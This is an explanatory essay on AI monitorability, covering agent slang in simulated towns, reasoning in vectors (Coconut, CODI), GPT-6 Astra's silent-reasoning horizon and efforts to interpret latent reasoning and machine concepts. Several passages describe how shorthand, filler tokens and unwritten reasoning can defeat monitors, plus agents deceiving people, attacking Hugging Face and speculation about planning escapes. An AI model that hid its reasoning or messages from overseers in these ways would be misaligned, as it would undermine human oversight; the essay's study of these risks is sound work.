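In September 2026, Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, published results from Emergence World, a set of simulated towns where agents have roles and memories, earn and spend a currency, vote, and can amend a constitution. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) notes that the agents invented expressions without being told to or rewarded for it. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that the experiment lasted 16 days and that up to half of all messages in some worlds were indecipherable.

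The best-known expression is "the ledger remembers". An agent running on a model from the French company Mistral used it to warn the agents it worked with, and others began using it too. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports more than 5,000 uses in total.

Some newspapers described this much as they had described the Facebook bots, as in Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Panic as Advanced AI Systems Develop a Chilling 'Secret' Language* (2026) went further, stating in its full headline that humans can no longer decode the language. Fernández de Lis's headline gives the agents a motive, shutting humans out, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which the researchers didn't ask for the expressions. The article also mentions episodes of deliberate deception, but an agent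 can deceive people in ordinary English.

Slang seems a better description of the agents' phrases than "secret language", a label that SmarterArticles also rejects. The agents used English words in messages that the researchers could read, and the meaning of a phrase was often clear from how they used it. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes two sentences from the agents that readers may need little help to understand. The first is "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time." Baronchelli explains that agents in one town called independent reviewers "cold hands", so the sentence probably means that a paper went through three independent reviews and became more accurate after each. The second is "True kintsugi begins with accountability, not poetry." Kintsugi is the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery with visible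 gold seams, so the agent seems to mean that putting a mistake right starts with admitting it.

Enough slang can still prevent effective oversight. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, made this point by distinguishing between observing the agents and understanding them. The researchers had every message, but much of the conversation was incomprehensible on a first reading. A monitor that checks messages as agents send them could have the same difficulty, because it may read each message only once.

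Downes also notes that groups with a mixture of models developed less slang. This fits with GPT-4o's advantage in reading its own messages, since one copy of a model is likely to interpret another copy's phrasing correctly. Mixing models may therefore be an easy way to keep agents' messages closer to ordinary English, although neither study tested it as a safety measure.

### Ordinary words with a local meaning

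Baronchelli emphasises that plain words can take on a meaning specific to one group. An agent introduces an expression, others adopt it, and soon they use it without explanation. Agents in Emergence World even used some expressions as patterns for making new ones. A reader who joins late recognises the English words but has missed the explanation. "Cold hands" is odd enough to make a careful reader stop, but "clean null", the phrase that became a result code, could pass for ordinary scientific jargon.

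The meaning of a phrase may remain slightly uncertain even after people have noticed it. Baronchelli takes "the ledger remembers" to mean that past actions will count against an agent. SmarterArticles interprets it more neutrally, as meaning that others will consult the record and that reputations build up over time. In that sense, an agent might also use the phrase to encourage good work. An investigator could compare what agents were responding to when they used the phrase and what the recipients did next.

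In a larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli et al., 2026) tracked the names that agents coined in 2,557,395 messages from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared. Adoption was highest close to the agent that had coined the name. An investigator may therefore need only a fairly short glossary for any one group, and the first few uses of a term are a good place to look for its meaning.

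That glossary may not help much with the next group. In follow-up experiments, the researchers gave agents objects with no distinguishing features, and separate populations settled on different labels for them. Agents can also coin terms quickly, as those in one town did when they tried to write outside their simulation and produced a burst of new names. A sudden increase in naming might alert an overseer that a group may have taken up a new project.

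### How quickly an outsider could learn each code

The last column of this table is a judgement based on how each code works. The judgement is for an outsider who has the transcripts and a description of the task.

| Case | What would help | What would get in the way | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook bots | Each bot's values and the final deal | The repetition may mean nothing | Quick to test, but there may be no code to learn |
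| GlossoGen | Reusable parts and the agents' postmortems | Codes that keep changing | Probably a modest number of rounds |
| Image games | The sender's dictionary | A new code for each set of images | Almost at once with the dictionary, otherwise mostly guesswork |
| Memory study | The sender's notebook and the objects on view | Strings that change meaning or cover several objects | Tens of rounds if the code is stable |
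| Simulated towns | The first uses of each phrase | Ordinary words that don't look like code | Minutes for a phrase the reader has noticed, perhaps never for one that looks normal |

The evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research have similarly been able to describe conventions that AI agents developed outside these experiments. Their investigation, which Baronchelli discusses, covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents had found a shared message board, where they developed shorthand and rules for coordinating their work.

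They published it in August, the month after the attack. Learning a code afterwards is enough to explain an incident, but a monitor can't stop one without understanding the messages while the agents are still acting on them. Agents can send thousands of messages in the time a person takes to study a few dozen, so even a code that anyone could eventually learn may change faster than the people overseeing the agents can learn it.

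## Can a model reason without writing, and can that reasoning be recovered?

A model can reason without writing, and the strongest models now solve fairly hard mathematics problems that way. Every language model does some reasoning inside a single forward pass. Developers can also build a model that feeds a vector back into itself instead of writing a token. Researchers have recovered much of the unwritten reasoning in small models of this kind, but it is less clear whether the recovered reasoning explains the models' answers.

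### More work inside one pass

A forward pass allows only a limited number of steps in a row, but a model can do many calculations in parallel. A person adding eight numbers usually does seven additions in a row, while a network can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and finish in three rounds. A model can also get further in one pass by doing more in each layer or by having more layers.

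Developers can also build a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times within a pass. If a 12-layer model runs its middle six layers four times, its calculations pass through 30 layers, although it stores the weights of only 12. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) points out that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. In September, the technology news site TNW (2026) wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed reports that it limited visibility into the model's outputs to make the model more capable.

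### How Coconut feeds vectors back

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is the standard example of a model that reasons in vectors. Shibo Hao and colleagues trained it on worked solutions, which they gradually removed during training.

Suppose the worked solution to 23 × 17 has three lines: 23 × 10 = 230, 23 × 7 = 161 and 230 + 161 = 391. The model first learns to write all three. In the next stage, a vector replaces the first line, and the model has to write the other two lines and the answer. Training rewards it for getting these right, so it learns to put something useful in the vector. Later stages replace the second and third lines in the same way, until only vectors remain between the question and the answer.

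When someone uses the finished model, it works like this:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens the reasoning.
2. It runs a forward pass and takes the last layer's activation at the marker. An ordinary model would use this list of numbers to choose a token.
3. Coconut skips that choice and uses the activation as its next input.
4. It repeats this a fixed number of times, often six.
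5. A second marker closes the reasoning, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

In symbols, if *x* is the question, *F* is the network and *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ are the vectors fed back so far, then

*h*ₜ = *F*(*x*, *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ) and *e*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the last layer's activation at the latest position. In Coconut, *g* leaves it unchanged. A similar system called CODI passes it through a small extra network. Unlike Coconut, CODI trains a model to reason in text and in vectors side by side, and pushes the activations at one key token to match across the two.

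Besides carrying more information than a token, a vector might represent several lines of reasoning at once. A puzzle could, for example, give a long list of statements such as "every cat is a mammal" and ask whether Tom is an animal. Only some chains of statements lead to the answer, and a model that writes its reasoning has to choose which chain to follow first. Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut's vectors could hold several chains at once, letting the model gradually narrow them down to the right one, which computer scientists call a breadth-first search.

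### Opaque serial depth

The two designs differ greatly in how much reasoning they allow between readable points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that never passes through something a person could read. It quantifies the argument by Korbak and colleagues that long reasoning in a transformer has to go through text.

Suppose a 12-layer model takes six reasoning steps before it answers. If each step is a token, the longest unreadable chain is 12 layers. The model can use its activations for earlier tokens, but each layer only draws on the layer below, so a chain still moves up one layer at a time. If each step is a vector, the model feeds the vector from the end of one pass into the start of the next. Six vectors link seven passes, so the chain is 7 × 12 = 84 layers long. With *L* layers and *k* vectors, the chain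 is *L*(*k* + 1) layers long.

| Model | Longest unreadable chain, 6 steps | Longest unreadable chain, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, writes tokens | 12 layers | 12 layers |
| 12 layers, runs the middle six four times, writes tokens | 30 layers | 30 layers |
| 12 layers, feeds back vectors | 84 layers | 1,212 layers |

Unlike looping, which raises the limit once, feeding back vectors raises it with every step. Writing an occasional token between the vectors would not break the chain, because later passes could still use the earlier vectors directly.

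Counting layers is a simplification because each layer contains several operations in a row. The count also gives only an upper limit, since a model with a depth of 84 layers may do nothing useful in most of them. Finally, the measure treats every written token as readable, so a model that reasons in private shorthand such as "dorn" could have a longer unreadable chain than its architecture suggests.

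The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, all else being equal, until other methods offer similar insight into a model.

### How hard a problem can models solve without writing?

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well models reason without writing by having them answer mathematics problems without showing any working. It rates the problems' difficulty by estimating how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. The institute published its latest results on 2 December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to the Chinese news site ifeng (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

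*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a separate estimate from September, covers a wider range of tasks. It uses 37 sets of questions, from school exams to sudoku, with an estimate of how long each question takes a person. The model had to answer immediately, and the researchers confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. They then fitted a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as questions take a person longer. The model's time horizon is the time at which that chance reaches 50%.

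They estimate that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. The same project had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

The estimate is rough because many of the questions were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and a curve fitted to the 31 short-answer sets alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of questions that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. One commenter objected that nothing in the data justified the assumption. The researchers replied that Astra did badly on some much shorter puzzles, and that the estimate stayed between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours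 under the other versions they tried.

A horizon of 19 minutes doesn't mean that Astra can be relied on for anything shorter. On the same curve, its success rate reaches 80% only for questions that take a person about 90 seconds. Its ability also varies a lot by subject:

| Task, answered without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups, each needing the result of the last | 63% | 100% |
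| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The lookups are the clearest sign that Astra can do more steps in sequence, since a model can't start one lookup until it has finished the one before. Astra made no mistakes even with ten lookups.

Models can also do unwritten reasoning in parallel. The researchers added a row of counting numbers to the end of each question, which added no useful information but gave the model more positions at which to compute. With 500 of these filler tokens, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. Filler doesn't make an ordinary transformer any deeper, so the gain probably came from doing more calculations in parallel. An overseer reading the transcript would see only the counting numbers.

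Commenters on the estimate disagreed about how dangerous this is. One argued that a few minutes of human thought is enough to consider escaping and choose a first move that looks harmless, and that an agent could repeat this many times during a long task. Another thought that even an hour would be too short for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if AI companies were competent. The mathematics and puzzle results can't settle this, because a model that can do algebra well without writing may be much worse at planning that way.

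### Better pretraining means less need to write

Unwritten reasoning also seems to improve as a by-product of ordinary progress. Researchers at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity. The base model is the one that comes out of pretraining, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text:

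perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁))

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

A plausible reason for the link is that human text often leaves out the working. If a web page contains just "23 × 17 = 391", a model can predict "391" well only by multiplying within a pass or remembering the answer, and pretraining rewards either.

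The link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning is awkward for developers because lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining. They could stop rewarding shorthand or stop graders from seeing the chain of thought, but they can hardly stop training models to predict text well. draganover collected further evidence of a strong correlation and wants every frontier developer to publish the figures for its own models, as OpenAI has done. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and have more layers, so a correlation between models can't show how much each factor contributes to unwritten reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that some architecture changes also improve it.

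They describe a model's performance without a chain of thought as an imperfect proxy for how hard the model is to monitor. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and an overseer can then read it. But the overseer can no longer be sure that the model had to write it.

### Reading the vectors in small models

If important reasoning moves into vectors, overseers will need another way to follow it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether the reasoning in Coconut and CODI could be followed. They trained both on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, and gave each six vectors to reason with.

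They first tested whether the vectors affected the answers. They inserted the closing marker early, which forced the models to answer after fewer vectors, or none. On two sets of logic puzzles built from statements like "every cat is a mammal", the answers hardly ever changed. Models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their written reasoning. So Coconut's success on these puzzles doesn't show that its vectors carry out a breadth-first search, because it does about as well without them. Its success more likely came from training on the worked solutions.

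On arithmetic word problems, the models did use their vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then searched those vectors for the expected calculation steps. They used a simple activation reader called the logit lens, which treats each vector as if the model were about to write a token, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for each vector.

One problem was about a woman called Carmen, who takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, so she spends 30 + 40 = 70 minutes in all. Coconut got this right, and its activations look almost like a page of rough working:

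| Activation | Among its top ten tokens | Matching step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 | The numbers in 10 × 3 |
| 2 | 30 | Time spent on crosswords |
| 3 | "whereas", "plus" | None that is obvious |
| 4 | 5, 8 | The numbers in 5 × 8 |
| 5 | 40 | Time spent on sudokus |
| 6 | 30 | A number needed for the sum |
| 7 | 70 | The total |

To check many problems at once, they wrote a program that worked backwards from the answer. It looked for 70, then for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and then for the numbers that produced each of them. When the models answered correctly, the program found a complete expected solution up to 65–93% of the time. It did so less often when they answered incorrectly.

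Some of these matches could be luck. Seven lists of ten tokens offer 70 chances to find a number, small numbers are common in word problems, and the program accepted up to ten different solutions to a problem. The program also needed the solutions in advance, and an overseer usually wouldn't have them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried a second method, guessing what step a vector holds and testing the guess by changing the question. For example, if Carmen solved 4 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 in the second activation should become 40. The method found a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. A missing solution could warn an overseer that an answer may be wrong, but wrong answers are the ones whose reasoning an overseer would most want to read.

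### The same patterns without the loop

Even a month's worth of neat tables like Carmen's wouldn't show whether the vectors produced the answers. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (June 2026), Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues approached this question by looking for the same patterns in models that couldn't reason in the proposed way.

The most useful comparison was with a model that went through Coconut's training but received a "pause" token wherever Coconut would feed back its own activation. The token was the same for every question. If feeding activations back creates the patterns, they should be weaker in this model.

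On the logic puzzles, the pause model showed the supposed signs of a breadth-first search as clearly as Coconut did. On arithmetic, the logit lens revealed correct intermediate results more often in the pause model than in CODI. Even a GPT-2 model that had learned to reason only in text showed a similar pattern when the researchers forced it to process thought positions.

This makes sense because a network can do a lot of computation in one pass. A 12-layer network can work out that 10 × 3 is 30 without a loop, and the 30 will then be in its activations. Finding it there shows that the network computed or guessed the number, but not that it did so by feeding vectors back or that its final answer depended on the number.

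Removing the thoughts tests this more directly. On the logic puzzles it made little difference to most models, which agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe. The arithmetic results were more varied:

| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause model | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, with training stages mixed | 30.8% | 39.1% |

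The pause model contained more readable intermediate results than CODI but lost much less accuracy without its thoughts. A thought's readability is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

The model in the last row unexpectedly did better without its thoughts. It had continued to practise earlier stages of training, which include writing the solution in full, so it may have gone back to reasoning in text.

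Some of Coconut's large drop may occur because it always had vectors by the end of its training, so working without them was unfamiliar. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, reason in text, or reason through vectors. Reasoning through vectors improved arithmetic accuracy by at most 5.9 percentage points over answering directly, and slightly lowered it in two of the four cases.

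Aswal and colleagues also ran a test that leaves the thoughts in place. They gave a model one question, then replaced it with another that had a different answer, and copied the thoughts from the first run into the second. If the thoughts matter, the output should move back towards the first answer. They scored the effect as

1 − (divergence after copying) ÷ (divergence before copying)

where divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's original output. If copying cut it from 2.0 to 0.5, the score would be 0.75. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together had a strong effect in both Coconut and CODI. On the logic puzzles it had none.

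Both studies found that the vectors mattered for arithmetic and hardly at all for the logic puzzles, and in both, researchers could often read numbers from the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude from these numbers that the models often follow the expected solution. Aswal and colleagues would accept that only after a comparison with suitable control models and a test of what the vectors cause. Their standard is safer for an overseer, who might otherwise mistake a number the model happened to compute for the reason it gave its answer.

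### From GPT-2 to frontier models

These experiments show that reasoning in vectors isn't automatically unreadable. Their tests should also work on much larger models if the developer has access to the activations. The developer can stop the reasoning early, copy it between questions, and compare the model with one that lacks the loop.

But these results may be readable largely because of how the small models were trained. Coconut's vectors replaced written steps one at a time, and CODI learned to match a model that reasoned in text, so both started from human-style solutions. A frontier model that learned to use vectors through reinforcement learning would have much less keeping it close to those solutions. Its vectors could drift as written reasoning does, without the habits of human language to slow the drift.

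The problems were also easy to check, because each had a known solution of a few steps and the intermediate results were numbers, which are usually easy to express in tokens. A frontier model planning a week of research might use thousands of vectors. Researchers would have no expected solution to compare them with, and there would be no reason for each vector to resemble a word.

Even between the two small models, there was a hint that size could make reading harder. In three of the four combinations of method and model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined, the top ten tokens typically accounted for at least 90% of the probability. For CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, the larger model, it took the top 5,000 tokens to reach that share. Coconut on the same model showed no such spread, so size can't be the whole explanation.

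The studies also don't show how to recover what GPT-6 Astra does in a single pass. It reportedly has looped layers, which are a different design from Coconut, and the reasoning it does without writing on a 40-minute problem may not divide into steps. The logit lens would still return a list of tokens for any activation, even if none of them fit, because it can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary.

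## Could a network hold concepts for which people have no words?

A network could probably hold such concepts, although the best examples so far are ones that people could partly learn. They come from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and came to play better than any person. Such concepts are one reason why a tool like the logit lens may not produce a fitting token.

### A new code or a new idea

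In the garbled log "dorn 230 ilex 161 dorn 391", "dorn" might mean "makes" and "ilex" might mean "plus". If so, a dictionary would be enough to understand the log, because its unfamiliar words stand for familiar ideas.

Developers may be able to locate a concept in a network without being able to put it into words. Suppose a network groups certain chess positions together, and no player has ever noticed what they have in common. A developer might know exactly which activation marks the group and still have no words to describe it.

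People can understand a concept without having a word for it, and researchers can test whether they do. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input depends on some function of the machine. Examples include whether the model refuses to answer and, less familiarly, whether a particular neuron fires. To test whether someone understands a concept, a researcher shows them new inputs, asks whether the concept applies, and compares their answers with the machine's. Someone who consistently answers correctly has learned the concept, even if they can't explain it.

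### Could a language be impossible to translate?

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considered whether a language could be untranslatable because only its speaker could understand it. He imagined a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. Nobody else can know what the sensation is, so nobody can correct him. Wittgenstein argued that the man can't tell whether he is using "S" correctly or only seems to be, so "S" has no meaning even for him.

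A network's activations aren't private in this sense, however strange they may be, because a developer can copy the network, run it on the same input and get the same activation again. The developer can also look for other inputs that produce that activation, or change the activation and see what the network does. Wittgenstein's argument therefore gives no reason to think that a network's code is inaccessible to everyone else, though people may still be unable to understand it.

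Saul Kripke drew a harder puzzle from the same book in 1982. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both addition and "quus", a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A developer can test a network on larger numbers, but if it answers 5, the developer still has to decide whether it was adding and made a mistake or was following quus all along. Strange behaviour in a language model could likewise be a faulty use of a familiar concept or a correct use of an unfamiliar one.

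In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", and pointing won't help, because anyone who points at one also points at the other. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "same", and a different translation of that word could make the answer fit either meaning. Quine concludes that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still give conflicting translations, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

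Developers have far more evidence about a network than Quine's linguist had about the speaker, though Quine thought that even all the physical facts would leave the choice between translations open. But if two translations agree about everything a network could ever do, an overseer can safely use either.

A more practical danger is that two translations of an activation can fit every test run so far but differ in meaning. For example, an activation that appears whenever a model is being tested might mean "this is a test" or "this prompt is unusually tidy". A developer can easily write an untidy test to distinguish the two. Automatic translators have a related weakness, because a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation even if its words don't mean what they appear to mean.

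Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense. To recognise that a creature is speaking, and not just making noises, people have to credit it with detailed beliefs and intentions, which they could hardly do without understanding any of what it said. Davidson also rejected the view that a set of sounds is a language if most of its sentences are true, whether or not people can translate them, because he thought people have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation. To say when a sentence in that language is true, they have to state the condition in their own words.

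Davidson accepted that translation can fail in places, but thought that people can make sense of such a gap only if they can translate most of what surrounds it. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" differently. To decide which, the listener has to work out what the friend believes and what the friend's words mean at the same time. Davidson thought this was possible only if the listener starts by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, a policy he called charity.

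Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people who never developed mentally beyond the age of nine could not understand general relativity, but would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. He suggested that ordinary adults might be in the same position with other ideas.

Davidson's argument is about speakers, so even if it is right, it offers only limited reassurance about networks. An activation isn't a sentence that anyone asserts, and a network could fail his test for having a language and still act on internal states that nobody can interpret. Language models are a more hopeful case because they write fluent English about the world people live in. A concept without a word would probably be an exception among concepts that people mostly understand.

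Charity can be a problem in safety work, though, because an interpreter who assumes that a model's concepts match human ones may overlook the places where they don't. For example, a charitable reader of "clean null" would have accepted its ordinary scientific meaning.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for chess concepts that people didn't have. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggests moves and scores positions, and a search explores how the game might continue.

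The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They also assumed that when the search clearly preferred one line of play to another, some concept explained the choice. For each concept, they looked for a vector *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*. Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation at that step of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation at the same step of a rejected one. The dot product measures how strongly the concept is present, so the inequality means that the preferred line always has at least as much of it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that fit, they favoured those with most of their entries at zero.

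This produced many candidates, including concepts that people already knew and some that applied to only one position. The researchers narrowed them down in three ways:

1. They used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favoured concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. They tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions and apply it to new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
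3. They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games were consistently better building blocks for its vector. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed the last two steps. The third step tests novelty only roughly, because it compares games rather than what players know. A concept that grandmasters understand but seldom use could pass.

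Four grandmasters then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles and the continuations it had calculated, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each round | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
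| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, without a name or definition for any of the concepts.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, and the bishop then retreats to a square it could have reached at once. The detour takes an extra move but draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defences around the enemy king and later makes it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved gaining space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before studying the concept, then missed its move in a different puzzle afterwards.

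The results are encouraging but far from conclusive. The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero games, so the four may have improved just by getting used to its style. The last set of puzzles may also have been easier. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

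Schut and colleagues say that many of the concepts combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. English can describe the bishop's detour, but it is hard to know when the detour will work. These concepts are therefore close to the gaps that Davidson thought people could make sense of. But the researchers kept only concepts that the weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, so the study can't show how much of what AlphaZero knows a grandmaster would also be unable to learn.

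Go players have also learned from a machine. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move in their second game (move 37) that astonished experts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found human players have since improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) argues that people will take up a machine's strategy only if they can learn it, pass it on and see that it works. The last condition is easier to meet in games, where players soon find out who won, than in medicine or economics, where the benefits of an unfamiliar concept might take years to show.

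### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the general idea behind AlphaGo's 37th move is still a mystery. They propose coining new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts like this one. A long description might do instead, but would be awkward to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

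A new word also helps keep people from assuming that a network's concept is the same as the human concept it resembles. OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the network's concept probably differs from theirs.

To teach a model a new word, the researchers add a token to its vocabulary. Every token has an embedding, the list of numbers that the model starts from when it reads that token. The new one can begin as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word. The researchers then put the word into prompts, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each prompt with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training looks for the embedding *E* that minimises the average of

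*L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻)

where *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the two responses, and *L* is smaller when the model favours *y*⁺. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on Gemma, a small Google model, to learn which answers it rates highly. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the best and worst. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers they had requested as "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" the word. In one example, Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the word, which fits with its tendency to give refusals low scores. The word taught them something about how Gemma rates answers, but the difference in scores was small.

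Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained a newer version of Gemma on new words for seven simple concepts, then asked it what each word meant. To check each explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. In this table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

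| Trained concept | New word | Explanation based on Gemma's answers | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma could often explain a word it had only seen in use, which is promising for anyone who hopes to ask models about their concepts. But the row for "like" shows that a model can use a word perfectly and still explain it badly. In the row for wrong answers, the explanation was a set of instructions to give random strings of characters, refuse to engage or sound confused. These instructions produced plenty of wrong answers from the model, but they would give a human reader a poor idea of the concept.

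When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because the models respond to it as if it meant "brief", though people don't use it that way. Unlike "clean null", it didn't get this meaning from a group of agents using it together. Nobody intended the effect, and the models may respond to other ordinary words in ways no one has noticed.

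Most of the seven concepts were human ones that the researchers had chosen in advance. A better test of the original proposal used the probability a Gemini model would assign to an answer, a property with no ordinary name. Gemma learned a word for this and produced suitable answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it saw five examples instead. People can use the word to ask for such answers, but they don't learn from it what the answers have in common.

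In these experiments, the models could read the new words but not write them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains the numbers a model uses to output a word as well as the word's embedding, and teaches the word through questions about a trait that worries the researchers. A model that could write such words might use them to describe its own reasoning, but people would have to check that it used them consistently.

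### Do capable networks end up with the same concepts?

People might not need new words if networks came to share human concepts as they improved. A popular argument for something like this comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Huh and colleagues argue that images and text are both traces of the same world, so networks that learn from either should converge on the same statistical model of it.

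They tested this with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model saw the pictures and a language model saw the captions. For each item *i*, the researchers listed the *k* = 10 other items that each model's activations placed closest to it, and measured the overlap:

*s*ᵢ = |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| ÷ *k*

Here *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the two lists. If they share three items, the score is 0.3. Better language models agreed more with vision models. Among the 78 vision models in another test, those that could do more tasks were also more alike.

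Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Few representations work well for many tasks, large models are better at finding them, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also reproduced the finding that models trained only on text arrange colours much as people see them.

The highest agreement between language and vision models was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

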